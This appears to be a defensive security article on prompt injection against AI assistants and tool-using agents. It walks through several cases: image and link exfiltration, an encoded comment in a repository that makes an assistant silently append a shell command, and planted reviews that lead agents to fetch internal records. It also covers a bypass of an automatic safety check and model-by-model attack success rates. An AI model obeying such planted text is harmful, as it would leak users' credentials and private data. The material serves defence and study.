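A simpler rule would be for the chat page never to load an image from an address that the model wrote. This would have stopped EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the image chain in ReLeak, without anyone having to audit Bing or Teams. A rule against images from outside Microsoft would not have stopped either EchoLeak or SearchLeak, because in both attacks the browser contacted only Microsoft.

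Users would lose some pictures. Copilot's allow-list included LinkedIn's image server and several SharePoint domains, which suggests that the page displays profile photographs, images from company documents and the like. Someone who asks for last quarter's sales chart would rather see the chart than read where to find it.

There are ways to give most of this back:

- The page could hold each image until the user clicks to load it, as many mail programs do with pictures from strangers. The attack would then need a click, and some users would click on everything.
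- A server could fetch images on the user's behalf. Reddy and Gujral mention such a proxy alongside a strict CSP. It would have to refuse addresses that the model composed, because a proxy that fetches anything is exactly what the attackers found in Teams and Bing.
- The application could store copies of the images it finds during its search and give each a number. The model would write only the number, and ordinary code would check it and insert the stored picture. The attacker's server would receive no request when the answer appeared.

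Stored copies look like the best of these options for an office assistant, because most of the useful pictures are already in the company's own files. They take more work to build and rule out pictures from the open web unless the application has fetched them beforehand. But the assistant reads strangers' email alongside confidential documents, so losing those pictures seems a small drawback compared with the private data an image address can send out.

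Links are harder, because people need them to check an answer against its sources. If the page allows a link to an address the model composed, an attacker can still put private data in that address and wait for a click, as in the first version of EchoLeak. The application could number links the same way, so that the model can cite a document but can't write its address. Neither rule would have stopped ReLeak's other two chains. The document generator would need its own check on links before it saved a file, and the code interpreter would need a working network block.

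## Tool-using agents: planted text that reaches a command shell or internal server

Copilot's code interpreter ran Python that the model had written. More often, an assistant acts through *tool calls*, structured output in which the model names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as an address to fetch or a command to run. Ordinary code then performs the action. Developers call an assistant that works this way an *agent*. Its sinks include command shells, databases and internal servers, so an attack can succeed even if no browser displays the answer.

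### A repository file that changes a command

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to any assistant that follows the standard. One such server, the open-source aws-mcp-server, lets an assistant run commands for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. In April 2025 the security company Snyk reported that the server passed those commands to a *shell*, the program that interprets typed commands, with too little checking. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-5277.

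Snyk Labs' *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker publishes a code repository with an encoded instruction hidden in a comment in one of its files. A developer downloads the repository, opens it in the code editor Cursor and refers Cursor's assistant to that file. The assistant decodes the comment, which tells it to add a second command to the end of every AWS command without mentioning it. When the developer later asks for a list of storage folders, the assistant writes the correct AWS command with the second command at the end, and the shell runs both. In the demonstration the second command only printed the current user's name, but an attacker could have used it to copy the developer's login keys.

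The attack requires the developer to point Cursor directly to the poisoned file, because neither downloading the repository nor asking a vague question brought the comment into the model's context. Cursor also asked for approval before running the command, but the command started the way the developer would expect, and Snyk believes most people would approve it without thinking.

The server did check that each command began with "aws" and did not directly call certain critical services. But the check did not account for punctuation that a shell treats as the end of one command and the start of another. EchoLeak's link filter failed similarly, because it parsed the text differently from the program that acted on it.

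### Passing the arguments separately

According to aws-mcp-server's *Releases*, version 1.3.0, published three days after Snyk's report, stopped using a shell. The repaired AWS MCP Server splits the model's text into a program name and a list of arguments, then has the operating system start the program with them. The punctuation then has no special meaning, so the AWS program receives an odd extra argument and would normally stop with an error. Like a parameterized query, this works whatever the planted text contains. OSV's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025) rates the original flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10.

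Starting the AWS program safely doesn't make every AWS command safe, so version 1.3.0 of AWS MCP Server also restricted what the model could request. For AWS operations, it used a deny-list, which names forbidden commands and accepts the rest. The list blocked creating users and switching off audit logs, for example, but not deleting stored files or reading stored passwords. The server used an allow-list only for the programs that could process an AWS command's results. That list, in *AWS Model Context Protocol Server* by the maintainer, alexei-led, permitted 50 programs, including some that delete files or send data to other machines. A planted instruction could therefore still do damage using only permitted commands.

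The project later dropped these rules because, according to AWS MCP Server's *Security Architecture*, people can get around pattern matching, the rules are hard to keep current, and commands that combined several programs bypassed the filter. Users now have to limit what the AWS account can do. If the account may only read certain data, AWS refuses a request to create a user no matter how the request is worded. This is harder to bypass than a list of forbidden phrases, but it works only if the user sets it up, and an agent whose account can read confidential files can still leak them.

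The same document states that the server is designed for a trusted user, the person who configured it. In Snyk's attack, the user was trustworthy but the instruction came from a file. The assumption of a trusted user may explain why, in December 2025, the maintainer rejected a later report of another command-injection flaw, in the handling of the allowed-commands list. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) aws-mcp-server AWS CLI Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (April 2026) describes that flaw but names no affected version, so it is unclear whether the flaw survived the removal of the filter.

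### Requests from inside the network

An agent that runs on a company's server can often reach internal addresses that outsiders can't, which makes its tools a route to server-side request forgery (SSRF). Snyk found this weakness in markdownify-mcp, a server that converts web pages and files to Markdown. One of its tools fetched any address the model supplied, and another read any file the server could read.

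Snyk combined the file-reading tool with a separate web-fetching tool in an agent running GPT-4o mini. When the user asked for a web page, hidden text on it led the agent to read a system file and send its contents out in a web address, as EchoLeak did with an image. The agent didn't ask for approval. Markdownify-mcp's maintainer accepted fixes in May 2025.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, measured how readily different models make such requests. They built TicketOracle, a test website whose assistant answers questions about concerts. The assistant's only tool fetches a web address and returns the contents. An administrative service on the same machine holds user records and can delete users. Outsiders can't connect to this service, but the assistant's tool can. The researchers deliberately left out any code that would check the address.

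They tested five scenarios. In the first four, the attacker types a request to the assistant:

- Port probing: contact a particular port on the machine, to learn whether a service is running there.
- Data leak: fetch the private user records.
- State change: fetch an address that deletes a user or an event.
- Blind request: trigger a similar change through an address that returns an empty reply.
- Planted review: the attacker leaves a concert review containing an instruction to fetch the user records. Another visitor then asks what people are saying about the concert.

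The researchers also compared two system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The plain prompt set no limits on addresses, while the hardened prompt listed the permitted addresses and event identifiers and told the model to refuse everything else. They ran ten trials of each case in April 2026. With the hardened prompt, none of the seven models carried out any of the four typed attacks. The table shows how many attacks out of ten succeeded in the other cases.

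| Model | Port probing, plain | Data leak, plain | State change, plain | Blind request, plain | Planted review, plain | Planted review, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
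| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planted review worked on only two models, and the hardened prompt had opposite effects on them. It protected GPT-oss completely, but Llama's failures rose from six to ten. The review's wording may explain Llama's result. The review included a false update that added the administrative address to the list of permitted addresses, and only the hardened prompt contained such a list to change.

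The rise from six to ten is weak evidence that hardening made Llama worse, because all ten trials ran in one conversation and each answer could influence the next. The result does show that the list of permitted addresses failed to protect Llama. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the list catches bad addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them, but the list was only text in the prompt, so the model itself had to apply it.

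A model's resistance to typed attacks was a poor predictor of its resistance to planted ones. Qwen and DeepSeek obeyed nearly every typed request but never obeyed the one planted in the review. GPT-oss refused to leak the user records when an attacker asked for them directly, yet leaked them in half the trials when the request was planted in a review. The zeros for the review may include trials in which the assistant made the forbidden request, because an attack counted as successful only if the assistant also repeated the fetched data to the visitor.

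Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application accept only an event identifier from the model and build the address itself. They also recommend network rules that stop the assistant's server from contacting internal services, and a login on the administrative service. Any of these should have stopped the requests for user records, even with Llama, but the experiment did not measure these or any other code-level defences.

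*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* had described the equivalent attack on databases three years earlier, in August 2023. It called the attack P2SQL, for "prompt-to-SQL", after the language that databases use. The study tested seven models in applications built with LangChain, a library that can turn a user's question into a database query and run it, and found the applications highly vulnerable. In an indirect version of the attack, the attacker stored a record that made the chatbot tell later users there were no job postings. The study also proposed four defences. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on the newer models they tested without success, although they did not try to refine the wording.

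### How often current models obey

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol, one of its newer models. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. That is a failure rate of about 2.9% for planted text, compared with 0.01% for typed text. Khodayari and colleagues measured a lower rate, 1.6%, but most of their injections were crude, so the comparison doesn't suggest that models have become worse.

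Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) states that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card.

Low attack success rates on a fixed set of tests may not hold against a determined attacker. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test "auto mode" in Claude Code, its programming agent. This mode replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this setting, and it worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

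Both results can be right. The firm's 720 runs showed that the agent resisted those 72 scenarios, and Rehberger needed only one outside that set. The security company PromptArmor also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its test built around office work. PromptArmor and OpenAI have opposite commercial incentives, but both companies' results show a failure rate above zero.

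### An illustration with 10,000 planted reviews

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose attackers plant 10,000 reviews on a ticket site, the assistant reads each one once, and the model obeys 1% of them:

```
10,000 reviews × 0.01 = 100 bad tool calls
```

At GPT-6 Sol's failure rate there would be 287. An attacker who needs only one success needs far fewer reviews. If each review has an independent 1% chance of working, 300 reviews give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

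Now suppose the site's code accepts only a valid event number from the model, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend. The assistant can look up an event, cancel the visitor's own ticket for it or, when an organiser is using the site, cancel the whole event. The 100 bad calls might divide like this:

| What the call asks for | Calls | Event-number check | Permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an internal address | 60 | Blocks | Not needed |
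| Cancel a whole event | 25 | Accepts | Blocks, unless the visitor is an organiser |
| Cancel the visitor's own ticket | 15 | Accepts | Accepts |

The event-number check blocks all 60 internal addresses because an address isn't an event number, and it would do so even if the model obeyed every review. It can't stop the other 40 calls, because in those the attacker chose the number of a real event.

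A permission check must determine whether the visitor may perform an action, using the visitor's rights rather than the assistant's. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian retell a case in which a public chatbot without such a check gave out customers' email and delivery addresses to anyone who supplied an order number in the right format, and the numbers were easy to guess. In the ticket example, the permission check stops the 25 attempts to cancel a whole event, as long as none of the visitors is an organiser. It allows the last 15 because visitors may cancel their own tickets.

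The site could ask for confirmation before those 15 cancellations. A visitor who had only asked about reviews would probably notice a question about cancelling Friday's ticket. The site's code should generate the question from the actual tool call, because a model that has obeyed the review might describe the action misleadingly. Confirmation works better for a ticket than for a command. Snyk's developer could see the command before approving it, but would have had to read it to the end and understand the addition to spot the attack.

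Programs also differ in how much they show the user. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) compared seven assistants that use MCP on criteria such as whether they displayed a tool's arguments, warned the user and isolated the programs they ran. Claude Desktop had strong protections, while Cursor was highly susceptible to attacks that included hidden arguments. Frequent approval requests are also a nuisance, and people may start accepting them by habit. Claude Code's auto mode, which drops most of these requests, became the default in August 2026.

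### Tracking where a request came from

The remaining option is to record where the data came from and limit what it can influence. Checking the event number's origin would not be enough here. If the review says to cancel the visitor's next concert, the model can look up the genuine number in the site's own trusted database, so the number would pass the check even though the decision to cancel came from a stranger.

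CaMeL, a design for protecting agents, addresses this by separating the plan from the data. The model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a question about reviews, the plan would be to fetch the reviews and summarise them. Text in a review can change the summary but can't add a cancellation to the plan.

CaMeL also checks the data in each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox that allows email. The sandbox can't distinguish a normal message from a plausible one that sends confidential data to an attacker, but CaMeL can block the second based on where its contents or recipient came from.

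This protection makes an agent less flexible. A fixed plan suits "summarise the reviews" but not "read the organiser's email and do what it asks", where the user wants outside text to decide the next step. Somebody also has to write the rules for each tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make it difficult to provide strong guarantees about data flow, and argues for a stricter language.

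Other designs track data through the agent's run without fixing the plan in advance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Fides, which labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces those labels while the agent runs. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs afterwards how outside text influenced a tool call. It looks for copied text, influence on the agent's decisions, and effects that appear only later, such as those of an instruction saved in memory.

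The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. It found 93.5% of the cases in which outside data had reached a sink, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and Fides scored 0.522 on a measure that combines both kinds of error, where 1 is perfect. The researchers built the test themselves around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint was designed to find, which probably gave it an advantage. If its detection rate were the same on the ticket site, it would miss about one of the 15 unwanted cancellations.

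NeuroTaint only audits finished runs, so it would report the other 14 without preventing them, and the test did not measure how many useful tasks it would interrupt if it blocked calls. About 8% of its alarms were false, but correct alarms could be a bigger problem because some outside text is supposed to influence what the assistant does. When a visitor asks for a ticket to whichever concert has the best reviews, for example, the reviews should affect the purchase. A tracker that blocked every such influence would prevent the assistant from fulfilling that request, so the site would still need a rule for when a stranger's text may affect a purchase, or would need to ask the visitor before completing it.
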